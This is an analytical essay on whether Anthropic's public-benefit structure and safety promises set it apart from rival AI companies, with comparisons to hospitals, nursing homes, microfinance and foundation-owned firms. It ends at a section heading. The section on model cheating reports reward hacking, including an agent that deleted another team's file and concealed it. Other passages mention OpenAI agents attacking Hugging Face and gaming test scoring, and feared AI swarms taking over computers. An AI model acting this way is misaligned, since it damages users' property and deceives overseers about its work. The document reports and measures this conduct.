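Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after watching that mission-led company change. Former employees told Nolan that the founders didn't trust OpenAI's leaders with such a powerful technology, although personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei also played a part in the departure. The founders knew how a company's promises can fail, which was a reason to expect Anthropic to keep its own better than other AI companies would. They made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, gave an independent trust the power to elect most of its directors, and published a policy on when its models would be too dangerous to build or release.

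Mikhail Samin, a campaigner on AI risk, published a long case against Anthropic in late 2025. He argued that its leaders had broken or quietly dropped promises, misled supporters and lobbied against strong regulation, so its staff should treat it as an ordinary company racing to build AI. Readers can check some of his claims against public documents, but others depend on unnamed sources.

### The purpose and the trustees

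Anthropic's directors must weigh profit against the company's public purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". They must also consider the interests of people the company affects. Public benefit status protects directors who delay a profitable model for safety's sake, but it doesn't require them to do so. Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, and Delaware law protects directors who make an informed decision in which they have no personal interest.

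Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published in 2023, concedes this weakness and presents the Trust as the remedy. The Trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold Class T shares, which pay them nothing but let them elect and remove some of the directors. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, including Paul Christiano and the heads of the RAND Corporation and two global health charities. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

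Anthropic expected the trustees, who don't run the company, to concentrate on extreme risks, for instance by making sure managers test future models for catastrophic dangers instead of rushing to be first. It promised that the trustees would elect a majority of the board within four years, and they did. In May 2026, The Information listed seven directors: Dario and Daniela Amodei, an investor, and four people who had run or helped to found large companies, including Netflix and Novartis. None of those four is known mainly for work on AI risk.

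A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. Anthropic said it allowed this because nobody gets such an experiment right at the first attempt. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that the Trust is meant to resist people with enormous financial incentives, and that careless drafting could leave it too weak to do so even if nobody meant to sabotage it. The legal scholars whose paper Fortune (2026) describes raise the same problem but still prefer Anthropic's arrangement to OpenAI's.

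The trustees' power is untested, because they have never publicly removed a director or opposed a decision. OpenAI's board had a stronger power in 2023, because it could dismiss the chief executive directly, but when it did so, it had to reinstate him within five days.

### What early supporters thought they heard

Dustin Moskovitz, an investor in Anthropic's first round, believed that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen got a similar impression from talking to Dario Amodei in October 2022, which was that Anthropic would train leading models for research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for a competitor to move first. Samin says that Nishad Singh, an FTX executive and early investor, thought so too.

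The first two Claude models fitted this description. Then, in March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as better than its rivals' best models, and the company has often led since.

Nobody has published a written promise, and some employees have said that holding back was a temporary strategy, not a commitment. That may be true, but a simple misunderstanding is unlikely if three people independently came away with the same idea. Most likely, Amodei described his plan at the time, his listeners took it as a promise, and Anthropic later changed the plan quietly. Even if it never promised anything, Anthropic owed an explanation to investors who had put in money partly because they thought it wouldn't speed up the race.

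### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 to decide in advance when it would stop. The company promised not to train or deploy a model without the safeguards that the model's capabilities required, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

The policy changed Anthropic's behavior. In May 2025 the company couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It therefore released the model with stricter protections (ASL-3), including filters to block dangerous answers and tighter security against theft. A company without such a policy might have waited for proof of danger.

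But Anthropic has also rewritten the policy eight times. These were the changes that mattered most, and how it disclosed them:

| Date | Change | Disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of every three | Announced |
| October 2024 | No more promise to plan and budget for a pause | Not in the list of changes |
| October 2024 | No more promise to define tests for the next danger level before reaching the current one | Listed only in March 2025, as a new change |
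| May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Listed, about a week before the release of Claude Opus 4 |
| February 2026 | No more promise to meet fixed safety standards whatever rivals do | Announced, with reasons |
| April 2026 | Trustees may request outside reviews of risk reports and must approve the reviewers | Announced |
| July 2026 | At least 200 employees see full risk reports, instead of everyone with regular clearance | Announced |

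In October 2024 Anthropic openly admitted some small failures. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, though it judged the added risk minimal. Samin's best evidence is that Anthropic had dropped its promise to prepare for the cost of a pause and didn't mention this in its list of changes that month. In the same list, Anthropic stressed that it still wouldn't train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

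Anthropic handled its non-disparagement agreements less well. Until 2024 some departing employees signed agreements not to criticise the company. Anthropic dropped the practice after Oliver Habryka made it public, and a co-founder said that some agreements had been unclear about whether the people who signed them could disclose them. The researcher Neel Nanda replied that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to do so. In its current policy Anthropic promises that no such clause will stop anyone from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists.

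### The promise to pause

The most important change came in February 2026. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model only if its capabilities were well below the danger thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces this rule with a list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens and a list of recommendations for every developer. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

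Anthropic argued that the world's safety depends on all developers. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, it said, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't yet happened.

Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is being careful, it will wait until it is at least as careful as they are. In a close race against even one careless rival, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. This is the most likely situation, and the one in which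 the race model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts that developers will take the fewest precautions.

The new position is consistent with the reasons for founding Anthropic and more honest than a promise the company no longer intended to keep. Anthropic also made the change openly. But the old promise was valuable because it didn't depend on what competitors did. In March 2024 Evan Hubinger had described the plan as writing commitments that would ensure Anthropic didn't contribute to catastrophic risk, and then scaling only within them. Anthropic gave up that assurance before a rival had forced it to choose between the promise and its competitive position.

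### Crossing a threshold

The policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects two years of normal progress in one year, AI plausibly explains much of the speedup, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. For example, if effective computing power normally grows ninefold a year, from better chips and algorithms together, doubling the rate of progress would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year.

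On 10 November 2026, nine days before its listing, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and on what it expected of later models, not on what its current models had done. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier the company had said, though without certainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned a single model and the later one concerned the direction of the company's research.

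Anthropic could have waited for a model that clearly crossed the line, so this was a fairly cautious reading of its own rule. Securities law also gave it a strong reason to be candid, since a company that hides important facts from investors can be sued. Five days earlier, METR had published its own estimate of a doubled pace.

Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and risk reports that outsiders review, but not to slowing down. Its recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. Under them, a developer would have to show that even a malicious insider, including the chief executive, couldn't get much help from its models in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic has also promised to delay while it is far ahead, but that promise probably doesn't apply because OpenAI's models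 are too close behind.

The risk reports therefore serve much of the purpose that fixed promises used to serve. METR found that the August 2026 report had understated how much AI research at Anthropic was accelerating. The report covered events only up to 15 July, and Amodei has dated the acceleration to roughly that summer, so the cut-off may explain part of the gap. But a report that is too reassuring about the fastest-growing risk can't replace a rule about when to stop. To Anthropic's credit, METR could make this criticism because the company had opened its records to outside evaluators.

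### Lobbying on regulation

In July 2023 Amodei told the Senate that the law should require tests and audits of powerful models. The following year California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to write safety plans and let the state sue those whose plans were inadequate. Anthropic asked that the state be allowed to sue only if a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. It argued that the science was too young for fixed rules, and that applying its own policy to one product launch had revealed many ambiguities.

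That is a reasonable argument against detailed rules, but liability after the event is a poor remedy for a disaster that might leave nobody to sue. By Samin's count, the legislature met five of Anthropic's nine requests in full and three in part. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally support it. The governor vetoed the bill. Samin also says that the company tried to stop the bill and that, in private meetings in Europe, it opposed mandatory safety policies. Those claims are harder to check because he relies partly on unnamed sources.

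In 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder, warned that fines under New York's RAISE Act posed "a real risk to smaller companies". The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, so the warning was misleading. Amodei wrote that year that laws should focus narrowly on transparency. Anthropic had moved away from his 2023 support for compulsory testing and auditing without saying so clearly. It returned to that position openly once it thought the danger was close, and Amodei called for both again in November 2026.

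### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic more visibly lost business by keeping to a principle in its dispute with the Department of War. It had a contract worth up to $200 million and supplied Claude for classified work, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses. Amodei refused, and on 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for companies that might help a foreign adversary. The label threatened Anthropic's sales to every company that works for the military. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours and said it included similar limits.

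On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic had kept its promise without knowing whether it would win.

The principle was narrower than some admirers thought. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because current AI was too unreliable, but he didn't rule them out permanently. Tangermann (2026) notes in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* that the Pentagon relied heavily on Anthropic's technology in its war on Iran. The refusal also brought Anthropic favourable publicity and new customers. Even so, a company that cared only about money would probably have accepted Hegseth's terms.

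Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up "revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Besides the delay of the first Claude, he can also point to two later decisions. In September 2025 the company stopped selling to Chinese-owned businesses, and in April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws. These examples count against Samin's claim that Anthropic is just another company in the race. But in each case Anthropic gave up some sales and kept building more capable models, so the examples don't show that it would give up its place at the frontier.

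### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In September 2026 Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to build its own successors, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He used "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make each model safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, rather than ending training.

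He proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with legal help from their governments. Finally, those governments would seek a mutually verifiable agreement with authoritarian states. In his November sequel, he asked for legislation that would also set a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves itself with little human involvement. He still wanted the United States to restrict exports of AI technology to China.

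The evaluators' step is the only one Anthropic promised to take on its own, and it has begun to do so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's prospectus that it won't slow down on its own. He also reads its core business plan as recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic says it needs to keep up with its rivals. Amodei is thus asking governments to limit something that his company tells investors it must pursue. The two positions are consistent only if a common rule binds everyone, like the regulator's minimum in the race model.

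Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, especially on the advice of Amodei, whose company is in the lead. A limit on everyone's speed would protect the leader's position. Amodei's call for legislation partly answers this, because Congress would decide the terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei is wrong, evaluators and a slower pace won't be enough.

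### The listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The closing price that day valued the company at about $1.76 trillion, but its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion by the end of the month. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less because of the company's public purpose. The high price suggests that most investors didn't expect the purpose to cost them much.

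Anthropic warned in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", an unusual statement for a company to make when selling shares. Mowshowitz thinks the document still plays down the danger, because it mentions extinction only briefly and treats controlling AI as a fairly ordinary problem.

Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic created five classes of shares and sold only one to the public. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees elect a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public investors therefore can't elect any director without the agreement of the founders or the trustees.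 Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that the aim was to protect the founders from pressure by outside shareholders.

This reduces the danger that investors will overturn the mission, but it leaves seven people in control of it. Mowshowitz reads the new rules as letting the founders overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. He expects the trustees to take charge only once enough founders have left. Ann Lipton, a law professor whom Tangermann quotes, says that people either trust the founders and trustees to balance society's interests or they don't.

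Lipton thinks the real constraint on Anthropic will be its need for money. The company has $131 billion in hand, so it could survive a short pause. But Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, or about 12 years of revenue at the rate of its latest quarter. The founders control the votes, but the company still has to meet those commitments. Anthropic promised in 2023 to plan for this kind of financial pressure.

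Some former allies had stopped trusting the founders before the shares went on sale. Coxon had resigned. Steven Adler, who left OpenAI's safety team, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its vision of building AI that puts "safety and humans at the center".

The break matters for more than Anthropic's reputation. Samin thinks Anthropic behaved better than most of its rivals over California's bill because its employees had pushed it to. Early employees came mostly from the AI safety community, but many of today's staff joined after the company had become rich. If the founders ever ask the employees to help them overrule the Trust, their answer will depend on how many of them still share the worries that led to Anthropic's founding and how much of their wealth is in its shares.

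## Do mission-led organisations behave differently?

Comparing Anthropic with other AI companies would test Samin's claim that it is an ordinary one. Since 2025, three groups have scored AI companies or their models in enough detail to make that comparison. The founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind set out to make powerful AI safe, unlike those of Meta, Microsoft and most of the others.

### Grades for policies and plans

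The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, using company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A (4.0) to F (0) in the areas each expert knew best. They could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades.

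| Company | Overall grade | Score | Current harms | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | C− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

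The three companies with a founding safety mission have the three highest grades, averaging 2.32 against 0.75 for the other six. If the grades were unrelated to mission, this would happen one time in 84, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

That figure depends on whether xAI counts as mission-led. When Elon Musk founded it in 2023, he said it would be a safer alternative to its rivals. He registered it as a public benefit corporation, but it had dropped that status by May 2024. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team. If xAI is included, the four mission-led companies rank first, second, third and seventh, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in 18.

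The grades mostly reflect what companies publish and promise. The Future of Life Institute can't check the companies' claims, and it knows little about how well they protect their models from theft. The "current harms" column comes closest to measuring results, because it includes safety benchmarks and companies' responses to serious incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba are only one step below OpenAI in that column, although their overall grades are far lower.

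The institute borrowed its indicators for company safety policies from SaferAI, a non-profit. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which began as SaferAI's work, contains 780 judgements about such policies. But *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), an Axios article drawing on the index, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development. The companies with a safety mission made stronger promises than most, but both they and Meta, which never had such a mission, retreated from their promises.

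### Promises to the White House

In 2023 fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House, and Apple joined them a year later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company lets outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes.

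OpenAI scored 83 per cent, Anthropic 80, Google 77 and Microsoft 73. Amazon and Meta both scored 67, and Apple came last with 13. The average was 53. Mission-led companies ranked highest, but Anthropic's lead of two questions out of 30 over Microsoft, a conventional software company, means very little because the two scorers had at first disagreed about a quarter of all the answers.

Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, predicts the scores much better. Its six members averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. Three of the six (Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) had no founding mission to make AI safe. Inflection had a public-spirited founder, Mustafa Suleyman, who started it as a public benefit corporation after leaving DeepMind, but it scored 37 per cent, the same as the defence contractor Palantir. Inflection's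 low score may be partly because most of its staff had left for Microsoft in March 2024.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured disclosure, and a company may do something without disclosing it. The average score for protecting the files that contain a trained model was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero, but a company might sensibly keep quiet about its security. Some points were also easy to get. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound, some of them because they don't make any. Meta got its child-protection point for working with child-safety charities, even though encryption on its own platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

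One question was whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, meaning that it names the team and gives it resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection passed, even though OpenAI came first overall.

### Which models cheat

It is harder to improve a model's behaviour with a well-written document. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. One of them is for reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

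| Developer | Model | Runs in which it cheated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

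Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Four models that anyone can download cheated in 17 to 44 per cent of runs. The Ukrainian report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) lists Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot as the makers of such models.

Google DeepMind doesn't fit the pattern. Its founders were worrying about human extinction in 2010, but it made the worst model in the test. The gap between its best and worst models is 55 points, which is more than the gap between OpenAI's best model and xAI's. Claude Opus 5 also cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5. A company's founders are the same for all its models, so their intentions can't explain differences like these, which presumably come from how the developers trained each model.

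The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) came to a similar view. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. More capable models weren't more likely to cheat, CyberScoop reports, and the researchers suspect that training techniques are the cause. In AISI's hacking tests, three OpenAI models tried to cheat in 11 to 14 per cent of runs and two Anthropic models in 8 to 9 per cent, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). Gray Swan's results put the two companies in the opposite order. AISI tested older models on a different kind of task, so both results may be right, but neither is a good basis for ranking the companies.

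Gray Swan has a conflict of interest too. Its co-founder Zico Kolter chairs the safety committee at OpenAI, whose models ranked first. Faisal reports that Gray Swan funds its own public tests, under a written policy on conflicts, but also sells private tests to AI developers. It publishes its results but keeps the scenarios secret so that developers can't train on them, which also stops outsiders from repeating the test. There is no sign that it has favoured OpenAI. Google's newest models were among the strongest on another of its tests, which measures how easily hidden instructions can hijack an agent.

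Low cheating rates are also weak evidence of good intentions. A company that cared only about money would want them too, because customers notice when an agent deletes their files. OpenAI had another reason to reduce cheating after the attack on Hugging Face, in which its agents had been looking for ways to fool a test's scoring system. That embarrassment may explain its excellent result in December better than the mission its founders set out in 2015.

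### Too few companies, too many explanations

Even if all three sets of scores had agreed perfectly, they wouldn't show that founding intentions make companies safer, because the companies with a safety mission also differ from the others in many other ways. They have some of the most capable models, so they have more dangers to test for. They have billions of dollars and can afford large safety teams. They attract researchers who care about safety, and journalists watch them closely. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek also work under Chinese regulation, which has different requirements and gives them less reason to publish Western-style safety policies.

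Separating these explanations would normally involve finding companies that have one feature without the others, but there are hardly any. Meta has money, talent and plenty of scrutiny and still got only a D+, so wealth probably isn't the whole explanation. But Meta is only one company, and its leaders could have neglected safety for reasons unrelated to how it began.

The three careful companies are also not fully independent tests of whether good intentions produce good outcomes. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed training from human feedback together.

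Serious accidents would be a better measure than grades, but they are too rare to reveal even a very large difference in safety soon enough to be useful. Suppose an ordinary developer has a 20 per cent chance of a serious accident each year and a careful developer has a 10 per cent chance. With three careful companies and six ordinary ones, a researcher would need more than 40 years of records for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical threshold.

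The scorers may also share the values they are scoring. Two of the Future of Life Institute's indicators reward companies for answering its own survey and for endorsing a statement it organised in 2025 against building superintelligence. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, co-founded the institute. I doubt that this produced simple favouritism, since the panel gave Anthropic a C+ and criticised its military work. I worry more about the effect on what gets measured. None of the 37 indicators covers how a company treats the workers who label its data, for example, so a company could neglect them and still come first.

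### Hospitals that changed hands

Hospitals offer a much better comparison. Thousands of American hospitals do roughly the same work, some as non-profits and some for profit, and hundreds have switched from one to the other. Researchers can compare the same hospital before and after it switched, which removes many of the differences between hospitals.

In 2014 Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit with 631 that didn't, covering the two years before and the two years after each conversion (Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn’t mean lower quality, study finds*). Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converting hospitals and by 0.4 at the others. Scores for following good medical practice improved by almost the same amount in both groups (6.0 and 5.6 points). The converting hospitals didn't turn away poor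 or minority patients. Jha concluded that worrying about profit status is "a distraction" for anyone who wants better care (Harvard Gazette's *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014)).

Death rates among patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, rose by about 0.2 percentage points at the converting hospitals relative to the others. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 0.5. The result is therefore consistent with no effect, but it does not rule out one extra death for every 200 patients.

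Earlier conversions seem to have gone worse. The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* reports that data from the 1990s generally linked them to higher margins and higher mortality. *Changes in Hospital Performance after Ownership Conversions* (Shen, 2003) studied conversions between 1987 and 1998 and found that hospitals cut staff most when they became for-profit. It isn't clear why the later conversions look more benign. Medicare began publishing measures of hospital quality in the 2000s, which may have made it harder to save money by giving worse care.

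Hospitals don't convert at random, though. Fierce Healthcare's *Hospitals that switch to for-profit status do not harm patient care* notes that the 237 hospitals had been struggling as non-profits, and some might have closed or deteriorated without a buyer. Sloan argues in *Hospital Ownership Conversions* that conversions must be compared with what would have happened without them, and that some changes come from having a new owner of any kind. Shen's results support the second point, since margins also rose at hospitals that governments took over.

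Simple comparisons of for-profit and non-profit hospitals give mixed results. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* reports that 71 per cent of nurses in for-profit hospitals considered their staffing unsafe, against 54 per cent in non-profits. But *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* found that slightly fewer heart attack patients died during their first stay at for-profit hospitals (6.26 per cent against 6.53), though more were readmitted within 30 days. A non-profit hospital that has to compete for the same patients, doctors and insurers may not be able to behave very differently from a for-profit one.

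The kind of investor may matter more than an organisation's legal form. Sneha Kannan, Joseph Dov Bruch and Zirui Song reported in 2023 that after private equity firms bought 51 hospitals, complications such as falls and infections rose there by about 25 per cent compared with similar hospitals. In-hospital deaths fell slightly, but a doctor quoted by MDedge attributes this to younger, healthier patients and more transfers to other hospitals.

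### Nursing homes and hidden quality

Ownership seems to matter more in nursing homes. Studies in the United States and Sweden found that some measures of quality fell after homes became for-profit, according to *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care*. American homes that gave up for-profit status generally improved, but the improvement began before they converted, so the change in status can't explain all of it.

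Two of the studies it reviews used distance to approximate an experiment, with data on almost 14,000 American nursing homes. People tend to choose a home nearby, so those who live close to a non-profit home are more likely to enter one. If distance is not otherwise connected with people's health, comparing residents who lived nearer to a non-profit home with those who lived farther away shows the effect of being in one. One study, of patients recovering after a hospital stay, found that those in non-profit homes were less likely to return to hospital within a month and recovered more of their mobility.

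Atul Gupta and colleagues estimated that private equity ownership of nursing homes raised deaths among short-stay Medicare patients by about 11 per cent, with cuts in nursing staff as one likely reason. Most of these homes were already run for profit, so the harm came from a stronger push for profit rather than from the loss of a charitable mission.

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann's 1980 explanation fits this pattern. A non-profit can't pay its surplus to owners, so its managers gain less by cheating customers. This protection matters most when customers can't judge what they are getting. A frail care-home resident may be unable to complain, and her family sees only part of her care. Hospital patients have other protections, because their doctors have professional duties of their own and regulators publish hospital performance figures.

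Advanced AI looks more like the nursing home in this respect, because customers can tell whether a chatbot is useful but not whether its developer skipped a test or ignored a warning. The comparison gives some support to the founders who wanted to limit the profit motive, but less support to the idea that a mission is enough, because non-profit status restricts where a nursing home's money goes every year, whatever its managers believe.

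### When lenders to the poor make money

Microfinance is closer to AI in another way, since idealists founded the field and investors came later. Charities began lending small sums to poor people whom banks ignored. As the loans proved profitable, critics feared mission drift, an organisation's gradual move away from its founding purpose. A lender makes more money on one loan of $1,000 than on ten of $100, so a lender that drifts should make larger loans to richer people.

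Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm looked for mission drift in 2010, using 11 years of data on 379 lenders in 74 countries. The average loan hadn't grown across the industry, and lenders hadn't shifted towards city customers or away from lending to groups. But lenders with higher profits per client, or higher costs, tended to make larger loans. They concluded that keeping costs down was the best protection against drift. In a 2009 paper, they had found no difference between non-profits and shareholder-owned lenders in how well the lenders reached the poor.

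Others disagree about that last point. Robert Cull, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Jonathan Morduch found in 2009 that microfinance banks typically made loans several times as large as charities did, and lent less to women. The charities charged higher interest, because a small loan costs nearly as much to manage as a large one. Loan size is a crude measure of mission drift, because a client who prospers may borrow more each year, as the lender hoped.

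An industry average can also hide extreme cases, such as Compartamos in Mexico. It began as a charity in 1990, became a company and sold shares worth about $450 million in 2007, while charging borrowers close to 100 per cent interest a year. Muhammad Yunus, who had won a Nobel prize for his work on microfinance, compared it to a moneylender. But Manuela Angelucci, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman ran a randomised trial of its lending across 238 areas and found modest benefits and little evidence of harm. The founders' supporters and critics had both expected much larger effects.

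### Companies owned by foundations

Danish foundations have controlled businesses for more than a century, an arrangement that OpenAI's founders also wanted. Foundations control Carlsberg, the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. A founder usually gives the shares to the foundation permanently, so nobody can later sell the foundation.

In 2018, Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned Danish companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other Danish firms. Supporters of foundation ownership often quote figures from Thomsen's research that give these companies about a 60 per cent chance of lasting 40 years, compared with about 10 per cent for others. Part of that gap probably exists because founders tend to give foundations companies that have already succeeded. Thomsen and Christa Børsting also found that foundation-owned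 companies had better reputations, paid somewhat more and offered steadier jobs.

This is decent evidence that the structure preserves a company, but not that it preserves a moral purpose. Many of these foundations exist largely to keep the business going, and a foundation that owns a brewery can fund science with the profits without making the beer less harmful. The foundations can use their power over the companies. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which holds about 28 per cent of the company's capital and 77 per cent of the votes, forced a change of board. The chair and six other directors left, and the company kept operating. OpenAI's board could not enforce its decision in 2023, but employees and investors had much less reason to resist the Danish foundation, because it was trying to improve the business.

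Danish foundations also answer to a public authority that can act against directors who neglect their duties, so it is hard to separate the effect of foundation ownership from the effect of that supervision in the research.

### What holds a purpose in place

A legal duty does little when nobody enforces it. American benefit corporations are the obvious test, but most research on them concerns how they raise money, and no study of their conduct is as good as those on hospitals. Many states require these companies to publish an annual report on the good they do, but in 2015 the law professor J. Haskell Murray found that fewer than one in ten of those he checked had done so. xAI was able to drop its benefit corporation status within about a year of adopting it.

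The evidence for outside inspection is stronger. Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena studied surprise visits by accreditation inspectors to nearly 2,000 American hospitals. Of the patients admitted in the weeks before and after a visit, 7.21 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.03 per cent of those admitted during one. At major teaching hospitals, which are mostly non-profit, the rate fell from 6.4 to 5.9 per cent. Staff presumably always wanted their patients to live, but they apparently took more care during inspections. The improvement faded once the inspectors left, which is an argument for evaluators who stay inside an AI company instead of visiting before each release.

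Who pays the inspector also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment with 473 plants, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some of the plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and checked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. AI evaluators still mostly depend on developers for access, and some, like Gray Swan, sell them services. Honest people work in those organisations, but some of Gujarat's auditors were surely honest too, and that did not prevent false reports.

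## Does effective altruism's money compromise its judgement of AI companies?

Like Gujarat's auditors, many AI safety researchers depend on money from people with a stake in the results. Much of their funding comes from donors who invested in Anthropic, and the company's founders and staff may soon give far more. This money can influence the research even if no donor asks for favourable findings.

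### Donors, shares and marriages

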